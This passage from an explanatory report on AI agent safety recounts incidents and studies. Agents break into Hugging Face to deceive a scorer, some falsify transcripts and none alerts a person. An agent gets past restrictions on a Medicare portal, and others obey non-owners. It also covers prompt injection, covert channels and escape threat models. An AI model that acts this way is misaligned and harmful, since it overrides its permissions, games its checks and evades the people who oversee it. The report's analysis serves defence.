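Real agents do not search independently. Copies of one model tend to try similar things, so if one misses a weakness, the others probably will too. If all copies did exactly the same thing, 1,200 agents would be no more likely to find the weakness than one. Different tasks, tools and starting points make their searches more varied. The calculation therefore can't predict how often a real group will succeed, but it explains why we can learn little about a thousand communicating agents by testing one.

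### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, agents broke into Hugging Face. Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later studied the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

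About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally restrict that model's cybersecurity work because they would have interfered with the test.

Impossible tasks were a large part of why the agents began to cooperate. ExploitGym's designers estimate that agents cannot solve 30 to 40% of its tasks in the intended way. The agent that founded the message board had concluded that its own task was one of these, and its first message asked for ideas. OpenAI's own report supports this explanation. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%.

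Within hours, the agents had a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. They didn't rely on it, because they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers they had not worked out. OpenAI ran no such check, but the agents shared this mistaken belief with one another along with their discoveries. Most of what they did next, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to learn about the supposed check and deceive it.

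One agent organised much of this work. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget, and the founder handed over its notes. The new agent then sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that received them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, so stopping this coordinator might not have stopped the attack.

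Some agents also accepted failure so that others could learn. Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so an agent working alone would have had little reason to try them. Recruiters on the board looked for agents whose budgets were nearly used up or whose chances already seemed poor, and urged them to volunteer. One agent with a large budget left hesitated, then agreed because it thought it had almost no chance of succeeding anyway. Another weighed the risk to its task against the small benefit to the group and declined.

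Containment designers can't always count on an agent to avoid actions that would end its run. An agent working alone may avoid them because it would then fail its task, but in a group, the information it gathered can remain available to the other agents after its run ends.

The attack grew quickly. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to obtain files from Hugging Face, another confirmed that it worked, and hundreds dropped other projects to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part. The agents then reached private databases and code. A large share stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

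The cooperation was often clumsy. Agents duplicated work, overwrote each other's files and made confident predictions that proved wrong. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. By 13 July the group still had no general method of deceiving the scorer. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several intermediate goals that similar agents working alone probably could not have reached, even with much more time. They say they can't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

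### Refusals and silence

Many agents recognised that breaking into Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom changed what they did. The investigators describe one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another continued but left Hugging Face's machines running, although it could have shut them down or deleted them.

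In one case, an agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset from an account that was not its own. Another agent objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. This shows that agents in a group can restrain each other. But the objecting agent was probably taking part in the attack too, and it advised getting the data directly from Hugging Face.

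No agent tried to alert a person. A search through about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some concluded that reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no way to do it, although they had not looked for one. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, as if it had the authority to settle them. OpenAI could have given the agents a clear way to report problems, but so few thought of reporting that it's uncertain how many would have used it.

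### How much the investigation can support

The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They received the board's contents and the transcripts, including reasoning, and estimate that these cover a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board from 7 to 13 July. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published text. The investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

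The amount of material was a bigger difficulty. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators found no case of deliberate deception, but are not confident they would have recognised one. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, mostly in small tests.

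The basic facts are fairly secure, because the researchers could trace messages on the board to the agents that wrote them. Findings about motives are weaker, because they rest on classifications by the analysis agents that the investigators did not check in detail. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, the analysis agents classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it belonged to a wider pattern.

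### Did the group make a difference?

One explanation is that working as a group had little effect on the agents' behavior. The forum comment *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us* argues that each agent gave more weight to its goal than to obeying the law or avoiding damage. On this view, a thousand such agents do what each would have done alone, and the remedy is to train better individual agents.

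The classification of motives gives this some support. Most agents joined because they hoped to learn something that would help with their own tasks, and only a quarter cited an assignment from another agent. But agents that cared only about their own tasks would not have sacrificed them for the others. At least one agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue. Most agents, however willing, could join only because one had found a way in and shared it.

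Running the same agents on the same tasks without any means of communication would help separate these causes, but the investigators report no such experiment. The more agents that still attacked outside systems, the stronger the evidence would be for the individual explanation over the group one.

Training may also have encouraged the cooperation. Forlini reports that OpenAI trains its agents to communicate with each other and does not regard this as a problem in itself. According to OpenAI, unintended communication increased sharply as training went on. Agents that are trained to cooperate may learn that other agents are useful, and then look for them even when their developers want them to work alone. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI has not shown that it was the cause.

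### When every agent passes its own check

Agents with good dispositions can still form a harmful group, as Bariach and Law argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, a November 2026 essay in the magazine Noema. Reid and colleagues conclude that testing agents individually is not enough, because some failures arise only from the way agents interact.

Suppose a company lets each of its agents pay any supplier up to €1,000 a day. Fifty agents each receive a copy of the same €900 invoice and pay it. No agent has exceeded its limit, but the supplier has received €45,000. A program that checks each agent separately would report fifty correct payments. To prevent the loss, the company needs a check on total payments or a shared record of paid invoices.

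Shared records can spread errors too. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, while four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist, and each agent lost more than eight hours of work.

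Nobody in this story was attacking anything, and creating an empty file is harmless. The mistake became hard to correct because one agent treated another's guess as evidence. The same mechanism made discoveries so valuable to the agents in the Hugging Face incident. A group that quickly passes on every finding will also pass on false ones, unless it records where each came from and checks it against something outside the group.

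Copies of the same model are likely to share their mistakes, and different models share some too. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models also tend to agree with what others have already said, so if five agents approve an answer, four of them may only be repeating the first.

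The obvious response is to test the agents together, in the arrangement they will work in, but this takes a lot of runs. The number of possible situations grows very fast with the number of agents, and testers have to repeat every run because the same starting point can lead to different results. In practice they simplify the test, which may leave out the interaction that later causes trouble.

### Agents that belong to different organisations

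Within one company, someone has the authority to change or stop every agent. Reid and colleagues argue that this authority shrinks as agents deal with outsiders. They distinguish three settings by the rules all the agents share.

| Setting | Who can set rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls all the agents | A company's invoice and expenses agents |
| Federated governance | Several organisations follow an agreed framework | A buyer's agent negotiates with a supplier's agent under a contract |
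| Open environments | No central authority exists | An agent deals with unknown agents on the public internet |

Misunderstandings are harder to catch when agents use an agreed framework. In one example, a buyer's agent sends a supplier's agent an order for 18 units of coffee, for delivery on 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier reads 18 crates on 3 July. The message is complete and in the correct format, so both agents proceed. Fixed formats reduce errors inside a company, but between companies they work only if both sides also agree on what each field means.

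When such an order goes wrong, neither company can see the whole exchange, because each can inspect only its own agent and logs. The buyer also can't undo a delivery or recover data it has sent to the supplier without the supplier's cooperation or a legal process, and both take much longer than the agents took to make the mistake.

In an open environment, a company may not know who is responsible for an agent that its own agent deals with, or have any agreement to rely on. Harmful text can also pass from one agent to the next and affect organisations that have no dealings with its source. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The count doesn't show how many agents followed the instructions.

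A company can become part of a multi-agent system without noticing. This happens to a company whose customer-service agent was built to talk to people as soon as a customer sends an agent in their place. Reid and colleagues therefore advise companies to work out how much of an interaction they control before choosing safeguards. For some problems, the available remedies are shared standards for identifying agents, common logs and agreed procedures for disputes, which no company can create alone.

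### Agents that check other agents

Cooperation can also make agents safer, because one agent can review another's work at a speed and scale that people can't match. In the Bun port, reviewing agents looked for faults in each change before it went in. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident also depended on agents, and say they could not have covered so much material in the time available without them.

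How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether it misses the same things as the first. Let q be the chance that one reviewer misses a given fault, and let ρ be the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The chance that both miss the fault is:

P(both miss) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.5 they miss 5.5%, and if they always miss the same faults they miss 10%, so the second reviewer adds nothing. A company that assumes the misses are unrelated could end up with ten times as many undetected faults as it expects.

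The evidence suggests that agents are useful but unreliable reviewers. Reid and colleagues cite a study of agents arranged as planner, executor and critic, where later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors and a flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure. The Bun reviews are weaker evidence. The compiler found about 1,600 errors after the reviews, but Sumner had kept the agents from running the compiler while they worked, and a compiler is better than any reader at finding certain errors. His method made sense because it did not depend on the reviewing agents alone.

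Judging conduct is harder than finding faults in code. During the Hugging Face investigation, one analysis agent described another agent's deceptive submission but did not make clear that the submission was malicious. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. It accepted their approval as a justification even though they were conducting the attack.

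Companies can make agents less likely to miss the same errors by using different models, having each reviewer answer before it sees the others' answers, and assigning one to argue against the majority. Using different models is not enough on its own, since AI Village already had models from several companies when the invented list spread. Reviewers also need something independent to check the work against, such as a compiler, a bank statement or the customer's original request. The company must also decide who may act on an agent's approval, because review offers little protection if the agents that propose a plan can also approve it.

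## Permission: what agents are allowed to do

Permission is what someone entitled to decide has allowed, including who may act on an agent's approval. It is easy to confuse with access, which is what an agent can technically reach, and with capability, which is what a model can do when nothing external prevents it.

Suppose the invoice agent works in a shared folder that also contains a file of staff salaries. While looking for a supplier's name, the agent opens the salary file. No software stopped it, but nobody had given it permission to read salary information, and the bookkeeper isn't allowed to read that file either.

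| | Question | Answer for the salary file | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Could the model do this if nothing prevented it? | Yes, it can read spreadsheets | Training, or a different model |
| Access | Can the agent reach the file? | Yes, the folder is open to it | Moving the file or changing the folder's settings |
| Permission | Has someone entitled to decide allowed it? | No | A decision by the head of personnel |

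If the company moves the salary file, the agent loses access to it, but the model's ability to read spreadsheets doesn't change. If the head of personnel asks the agent to compare salaries, it has permission but can't do the work until someone gives it access. When an agent has access to more than it is permitted to use, the company depends on it to stay within its permission.

Access is also easier to check than permission, because a computer stores access as settings, while permission may exist only in a contract, a job description or an unwritten expectation. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, also distinguishes the action a model selects from the authority the system uses to carry it out. The invoice agent might request only "open this file", but the harness could open it with an administrator's rights.

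### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public Australian data without permission. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public medical spending as part of an internal evaluation of its models' capabilities, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from a national health institute. It then got past the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from documents that the government gave to parliament in November.

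OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, in an email that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had opened patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI's public statement that its models "took actions we did not intend".

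Some security researchers questioned whether the agent had hacked anything. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that archived versions of the site suggested the site's own code sent visitors to a part of the server that required no login. The documents released later weaken this doubt because they show that the agency's staff had confirmed a vulnerability.

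Even if the portal had been fully open, the agency would not have chosen to publish those files. The objection has some force because people normally assume they may read an open web page, and an agent can't always tell a public page from one left open by mistake. But this agent had clues, since the site had repeatedly refused its requests, according to the prime minister, and creating a file on someone else's server goes beyond reading what is there.

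OpenAI could allow its agent to do research, but only Services Australia could grant the missing permission to read the agency's internal files. An agent that works outside its own organisation needs permission from both organisations, but its harness usually contains instructions from only one.

Neither OpenAI nor the agency noticed the incident at the time. OpenAI found it in August while reviewing records of past runs and notified the agency on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that in November the Australian government accepted a review's recommendation to make AI companies report such incidents. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so although the case shows that an agent can overstep in this way, it can't be used to estimate how often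 customers' agents would.

### Test agents on the live internet

An agent can also exceed its permission without getting past any barrier. From 25 to 28 July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise for agents 122 times. In 10 of the runs, AISI counted a total of 19 actions on the live internet that it had not authorised, some of them against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

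Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. The agents did not break out of their sandboxes. The containment worked as configured, but its designers had configured it to let the agents reach more than they were permitted to use.

Agents took an unsanctioned action in about 8% of runs, but these agents had no filters and were assigned to attack something. An agent that matches invoices has no similar reason to attack third parties. The totals also can't be used to rank the seven models fairly without the number of runs for each. According to the institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes, the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

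The paper also does not establish how far the model recognised that its targets were real. If it took them for part of the exercise, it misunderstood the limits of its permission, and clearer instructions or labelled targets might have helped, but better labels would have changed little if it knew the targets were real. In both cases, limiting its connection to the exercise's own machines would have protected outsiders, although it would also have prevented the institute from testing how agents behave on the live internet.

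### What permission is worth

An agent that may only advise leaves the work to a person. Suppose the invoice agent has matched 212 invoices and failed to match three. If the bookkeeper needs two minutes to enter each matched payment, she has about seven hours of work. If the agent may prepare the payments and she needs 20 seconds to check and release each one, she has about 70 minutes of work. If the agent may also pay matched invoices by itself, she only has to deal with the three that did not match.

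In this example the last permission saves the least time and removes the only point at which a person would notice a wrong payment, so a small company might reasonably refuse it. But a company with 20,000 invoices a month would spend about 111 hours a month releasing payments, so it has much stronger reasons to let the agent pay. A person who approves thousands of payments also checks each one less carefully, so their approval is less likely to catch a wrong payment.

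### Why least privilege fits agents badly

The standard rule for granting access is least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its current task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder set out the rule in 1975. It suits a payroll program, which reads the same tables every month, because the programmer can list those tables in advance.

Nobody can write such a list for a general agent, because the agent chooses its steps as it goes. The invoice agent may need only invoices, orders and bank records for 199 cases, then need a supplier's contract to explain the two-hundredth. If the company opens the contracts folder from the start, the agent has access it doesn't need during almost all of its work, but without that access it fails on the case where it would have helped most. The agent could ask for access when it needs it, but then a person has to be available to answer, and most of what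 that person knows about the request comes from the agent.

In practice, many agents simply receive everything. Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, studied OpenClaw, open-source software for running personal agents, which offers the same tools in every session whatever the task. They measure the excess with a ratio:

skill economy ratio = tools used / tools offered

An agent that summarised a document used one of its 15 available tools, a ratio of 0.067. The other 14 included tools for running commands and starting further agents. Across 500 tasks, this ratio averaged 0.053.

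The ratio has its own weaknesses. It counts every unused tool as waste, although some may be worth keeping for unusual cases. It also counts all tools equally. A command line counts as one tool but can reach files, networks and other programs, so an agent that has only a command line and uses it would get a perfect score of 1. Chen, Liu and colleagues make a related point in their survey: a mouse click looks like the smallest possible action but can confirm the deletion of important data. To apply least privilege, a company therefore has to consider the effects each tool can have, which takes more work than counting tools.

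### Borrowed credentials

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it log in as its user. The bookkeeper connects the agent to her accounts, and it can open everything she can, including her private email and the folder for the company's annual audit. According to *Agents of Chaos*, OpenClaw running on a personal computer can by default use all the files, credentials and services on that machine.

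A company gives an employee access to its documents on the assumption that a person will use it. She reads perhaps a hundred documents a day, knows which ones are none of her business and risks her job if she copies them. An agent with the same login can read thousands of documents overnight. Every request passes the system's checks, although the company never decided that a program should have this access.

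Borrowed logins also make the records less reliable. If the ledger lists a payment under the bookkeeper's name, an investigator can't tell whether she or the agent made it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes a design for systems of agents that separates identity from authority. A login establishes who is acting, but the system needs a separate statement of what that actor may do and on whose behalf. Giving the agent its own account would fix the records problem, but it would reduce the excess access only if someone also gave the new account narrower rights.

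### The confused deputy and prompt injection

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Suppose a supplier writes to the invoice agent and asks what the company pays rival suppliers. The supplier can't open the ledger, but the agent can, and it may look up the prices and send them. The ledger's access check won't stop this, because the agent is allowed to read the ledger. The check would have to cover whose request the agent is carrying out, as well as which agent is asking.

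In prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in material that an agent will read during its work, such as a document or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Language models are prone to this because they receive instructions and information in the same form, as text in a prompt. The outsider needs no login and may only have to send an invoice to the company using the agent.

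The AgentDojo test measures how often hidden instructions succeed against an agent doing simulated office, travel, banking and workplace-chat tasks. Sidik and Rokach ran it on DeepSeek-chat with no special defence, and the hidden instructions achieved their purpose in 90.3% of 949 attempts. This result covers only one model and one style of injection, and other models may resist better. Model training does help, as the same model refused 54 of 100 hostile tasks in a separate set by itself.

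Stronger defences can make agents much less useful. CaMeL uses one model to plan from trusted instructions and another to read untrusted text. This limits what a hidden instruction can do, but also makes it harder for the agent to change its plan in response to a document, which is often the reason for reading it. Another defence, Task Shield, checks whether each instruction and tool call serves the user's goal. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites AgentDojo results in which 2.07% of attacks succeeded against agents using Task Shield, and the agents completed 69.79% of their tasks.

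When these defences fail, the damage depends on what the agent is able to do with the injected instruction.

### Harmless permissions that combine

A company can approve each permission separately and still end up with a dangerous combination. Reading the customer list is harmless if the agent can't send anything outside the company, and sending email is harmless if it can't access confidential information. An agent with both permissions can leak the list. Similarly, an agent allowed to add and pay suppliers can add a fake supplier and pay it.

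Reviewing combinations of tools quickly becomes impractical. Fifteen tools form 105 pairs and 455 groups of three. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need about nine hours for the pairs and 38 for the groups of three, and would have to review more combinations whenever someone added a tool.

Repeated use of one permission can be just as harmful. Suppose the bank lets the agent make payments of up to €100 but sets no limit on the total. With a cap c on each payment and n payments, the most the agent can spend is:

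maximum spending = c × n = €100 × 200 = €20,000

At one payment every 20 seconds, the agent could spend this in about 67 minutes without ever exceeding its limit. It need not have any bad purpose. If the bank refuses a genuine bill for €350, an agent that treats refusals as feedback may split the bill into four payments, just as it would add a missing order number.

A limit T on the total changes the maximum to the smaller of c × n and T. With a total limit of €2,000, the agent would have to stop after 20 full payments. However, the limit also has to be high enough for the agent to do its work. If the company's 212 bills average €80, they total €16,960 a month, and any limit that lets the agent pay them all leaves at least that much exposed. The company could reduce the exposure with a different kind of limit, such as a list of approved recipients that the agent can't edit.

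### Authority passed to further agents

An agent may hand part of its work to others, and they need some authority to do it. Sharma and Shah's rule is that an agent can't pass on more authority than it has. If S stands for the set of things an agent may do, then:

S(second agent) ⊆ S(first agent)

Sharma and Shah's design also records who delegated what to whom, gives each grant an expiry date and lets people revoke it. Without a record of delegations, a company may log every call its agents make and still be unable to tell which actions followed from which delegation. Sharma and Shah propose this architecture but have not measured how well it works.

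The rule prevents authority from growing as it passes down one chain, but it leaves two gaps. One is that it doesn't limit what several agents can spend together. If an agent with a total limit of €2,000 passes that limit to five others, those five can spend €10,000 between them, much as the fifty agents with separate limits could all pay the same invoice. To prevent this, the first agent has to divide its budget among them.

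The other gap appears when one agent works for several others. One might give it the right to read customer records, and another the right to send email. Both grants are allowed under the rule, but the agent can now leak the records by email, which neither of the others could have done alone. Preventing this requires a rule about the agent's combined permissions, such as a ban on using authority from one task in another.

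### Twenty researchers and six agents

*Agents of Chaos* shows several of these problems together. In February 2026 twenty AI researchers spent two weeks working with six OpenClaw agents and trying to break them. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own machine, lasting memory and an owner who controlled it, and could communicate through email and Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines and edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions, so they could delete a prohibition as well as ignore it.

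The resulting paper describes eleven case studies. Agents obeyed people who did not own them, disclosed sensitive information, accepted impostors as their owners and passed unsafe practices to one another. Obeying someone other than the owner resembles the confused deputy problem, because the agent uses its owner's authority for someone who has no right to direct it.

In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner gave it a made-up password to keep secret, and later asked it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails. When she pressed it further, it proposed resetting its whole email account, and it asked her, not its owner, for confirmation before going ahead. The agent lost access to its mail after the reset, and it never properly verified that the secret was gone.

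The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, and this made the outcome worse. With one, it could have granted the request with little damage. But it had unrestricted use of the machine, and the only way it found to comply was far more destructive. Removing tools from an agent makes it safer only if the agent can't use the remaining tools to do the same job more crudely.

Permissions were also hard to state in ordinary language. The researchers told one agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept answering messages it had already answered. They revised the instruction over several days before limiting the agent to unread messages. *Agents of Chaos* rates the agents at level 2 on a 0-to-5 autonomy scale. They could carry out parts of a task but could not reliably recognise when to hand a decision to their owner, which vague permissions require them to do.

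The study was exploratory and did not estimate how often agents fail. The participants were looking for failures, and one example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. The researchers also departed from OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly, so a user who followed it would face fewer of these attacks. The paper also describes five attempts that failed, including one where an agent refused to help forge the sender of an email and one where an agent rejected a researcher's attempts at manipulation. The researchers chose which cases to present, so the agents' eleven failures and five successes can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

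### Credentials and tools for one task

One remedy is to issue credentials that fit a single task and then expire. The invoice agent might be allowed to read April's invoices and bank records for three hours. This would prevent it from keeping its bank login after the April job is finished. Jing cites a draft framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which an agent declares its purpose before it receives such a credential. Reviewers can then compare the declared purpose with what the agent did.

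Someone still has to choose the task's limits and duration. If the bank's site goes down for four hours, a three-hour credential expires before the agent can use it, and the agent can't continue until a person renews the credential. A company that issues a week-long credential to avoid this loses much of the protection a short expiry provides.

Another remedy is to choose the tools for each task. Sidik and Rokach's AgentWarden classifies a task by the user's first message and offers the agent only the tools that type of task normally needs. For summaries, it cut the list from 15 tools to four. About 12% of sessions did not clearly fit any type and received only read-only tools. The table gives the results on AgentDojo.

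| Setting | Tasks completed, all tools | Tasks completed, AgentWarden | Successful injections, all tools | Successful injections, AgentWarden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 90.0% | 90.0% | 96.1% | 95.7% |
| Travel | 80.0% | 75.0% | 83.6% | 80.0% |
| Banking | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Workplace chat | 95.2% | 95.2% | 65.7% | 60.0% |
| All | 90.7% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 88.9% |

AgentWarden reduced the agent's usefulness by only one percentage point on the 97 tasks without an attack, which is a single task and could easily be chance. But it also gave very little protection. Sidik and Rokach explain that these attacks arrive in the text that tools return, while AgentWarden controls which tools the agent calls. An agent that pays bills needs a payment tool, and a hidden instruction can misuse that tool without needing any others.

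Shorter tool lists work better against attacks that need a tool the task doesn't need. In a separate batch of 500 tasks, AgentWarden blocked all 70 attempts to run commands and all eight attempts to start more agents. It also wrongly blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write files. Sidik and Rokach attribute these errors to unbalanced training data for one of its filters.

### Separation of duties

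Accountants have long required that one person propose a payment and another approve it. Jing applied this rule, separation of duties, to agents that operate a computer. One component drafts an action, a second checks it against fixed rules, a third carries it out and a fourth reviews the records afterwards. Each approval covers one exact action and works only once. In such a system, the invoice agent could draft a payment, but only the component that carries it out would have the bank login.

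Jing tested the design on 313 cases, including 54 harmless operations and 117 workable attempts to get a forbidden action past the checks. Without any checks, 98.3% of those attempts succeeded. Separation of duties and its rules reduced this to 30.8%. Adding containment, in the form of a sandbox around the system, reduced it further to 7.7%.

The system also refused six of the 54 harmless operations (11.1%). With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 5% and 22%. The refusals happened because the rules allowed work in certain folders but the sandbox did not. The rules alone refused no harmless operations, so matching the two more closely might prevent many of these refusals.

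These figures come from one researcher's preprint and partly from a simulation of the sandbox. A rerun on the real sandbox produced a similar overall rate of successful attacks, but individual cases often had different results. The direction of the result is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Jing also tested whether models could do the checking themselves. Three models were told to require approval before anything dangerous, but they let through 78.1% of the dangerous operations. That figure includes cases where a model asked for confirmation, which Jing counted as approval, assuming that an unsupervised agent would approve its own request. When the same model judged the same case five times, all five answers agreed in only about half to 71% of cases, which is too inconsistent for a rule about payments.

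Separation of duties, which stops a clerk from approving her own request, assumes that the parties are independent. An agent might get its request approved through another agent that it directs or that shares its mistakes. Jing did not test such cooperation. A checker made of ordinary code avoids part of the problem because agents can't persuade it, but it can only apply rules that someone has already written. Jing's system sends the cases it can't settle to a person, who has to judge them from a request that the agent drafted.

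## Containment: limiting what agents can reach

An approval rule protects a company only if the agent has no way to act without approval. Containment aims to close off ways around the rule, and computer scientists were working on a version of it long before anyone built AI agents.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. For example, a company might calculate its taxes with a program from an outside firm. Operating systems could already keep the program out of files the company hadn't given it access to. But the program needs the company's income figures to do its job, and it might pass them on to the firm that wrote it. Preventing this is the confinement problem. It is hard partly because a leak usually leaves no evidence, unlike a bad calculation, which leaves wrong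 results.

The program can leak information through storage, for example by writing a file that its owner reads later. It can also leak information through a legitimate output, such as the bill for the service, or through what Lampson called covert channels. These are side effects that nobody designed to carry information, such as the load the program puts on the computer.

Total isolation, which bars the program from calling any other program, would close these routes, but Lampson considered it "quite impractical". He proposed that a confined program keep no memory between uses and call only programs that the customer trusts or has also confined. The trusted programs must block every remaining route, but Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify all these routes in even a moderately complex system. Where blocking a route would use too many resources, the customer can limit how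 much information can pass through it.

That limit is easy to calculate when the output has a fixed form. If a program produces n outputs and each can take k different values, together they carry at most:

information = n log₂ k bits

An invoice agent that may only mark each of 215 invoices as matched or unmatched can send out at most 215 bits, or about 27 characters of ordinary text. If it may also add a 500-character comment to each invoice, it can send out more than 100,000 characters, enough for a large part of the ledger. The bookkeeper may well want the comments, though, to see why an invoice didn't match.

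AI agents fit Lampson's rules badly, since buyers want them to remember earlier work and use many outside programs. Containing them is also a larger task than confinement, because an agent can do harm without leaking anything, for instance by deleting a ledger. But Lampson's point that confinement is a constraint someone imposes on a program when it runs, not a property of the program itself, still applies to agents, since the same model can run in a tight sandbox at one time and an open one at another.

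### What the boundary has to cover

For an agent, the boundary has six parts, and each of the properties that make agents useful adds to some of them.

| Part of the boundary | What to limit in the invoice task | What adds to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Computing environment | The files the agent can change and the programs it can run | Persistence, through repeated attempts and changes that outlast the run |
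| Network | The sites and machines the agent can contact | Permission to use outside services |
| Credentials | The logins for the bank and the ledger | Permission, which requires logins, and persistence, which keeps them in use for longer |
| Shared services | Folders and databases that other systems also use | Cooperation, and persistence when the agent stores its notes there |
| Other agents | What the expenses agent accepts from the invoice agent | Cooperation |
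| Trusted software that acts on the output | The accounting program that pays every line of the agent's payment file | Permission to have the output used without review |

Trusted software that acts on an agent's output is easy to overlook. The invoice agent might have no connection to the bank, but if the accounting program pays whatever is in the agent's file every Friday, the agent can in effect make payments, even after its run has ended. Ziv Karliner, who heads an agent security company, argues in SC Media that the boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output. His researchers presented seven cases involving popular coding tools where the sandbox failed because of how the agent interacted with trusted software outside it. Karliner has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is a natural extension of Lampson's rule, because a program that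 acts on an agent's files extends the agent's reach just as a program that the agent calls does.

Links between agents also make it harder to decide where the boundary ends. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a three-day workshop where thirty experts discussed such risks, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) recommend working out, before anyone approves a system, how one agent's failure or misconfiguration could cause failures in the agents that depend on it. This is expert judgement, not measurement, but it means that a sound sandbox around each agent is not enough if one agent's output can misdirect the next.

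### Breaking in, breaking out and lasting escape

Containment failures differ in what happened and in what it takes to end them, but news reports tend to call them all escapes.

| Breach | Meaning | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | An agent enters a system that it has no permission to use | Has happened, at Hugging Face and elsewhere |
| Breaking out | An agent gets past the limits of its own environment | Has happened, in OpenAI's tests and internal use |
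| Lasting escape | A model keeps running where its developer can't stop it | Hypothetical, as far as published accounts show |

An agent can escape its sandbox without breaking into another system, as OpenAI's model did to post results in a public contest. If an agent's environment already lets it reach another system, it can break into that system without escaping.

Lasting escape would take much more. The model would need a copy of its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces, along with powerful computers to run them on and a way to keep those computers running. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* uses a related term, "rogue deployment", for a model that runs without its developer's safety measures, whether inside or outside the developer's data centre. An agent that has broken into another company's server is still a serious problem, but the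 developer can stop the agent as long as it depends on a model that the developer hosts.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

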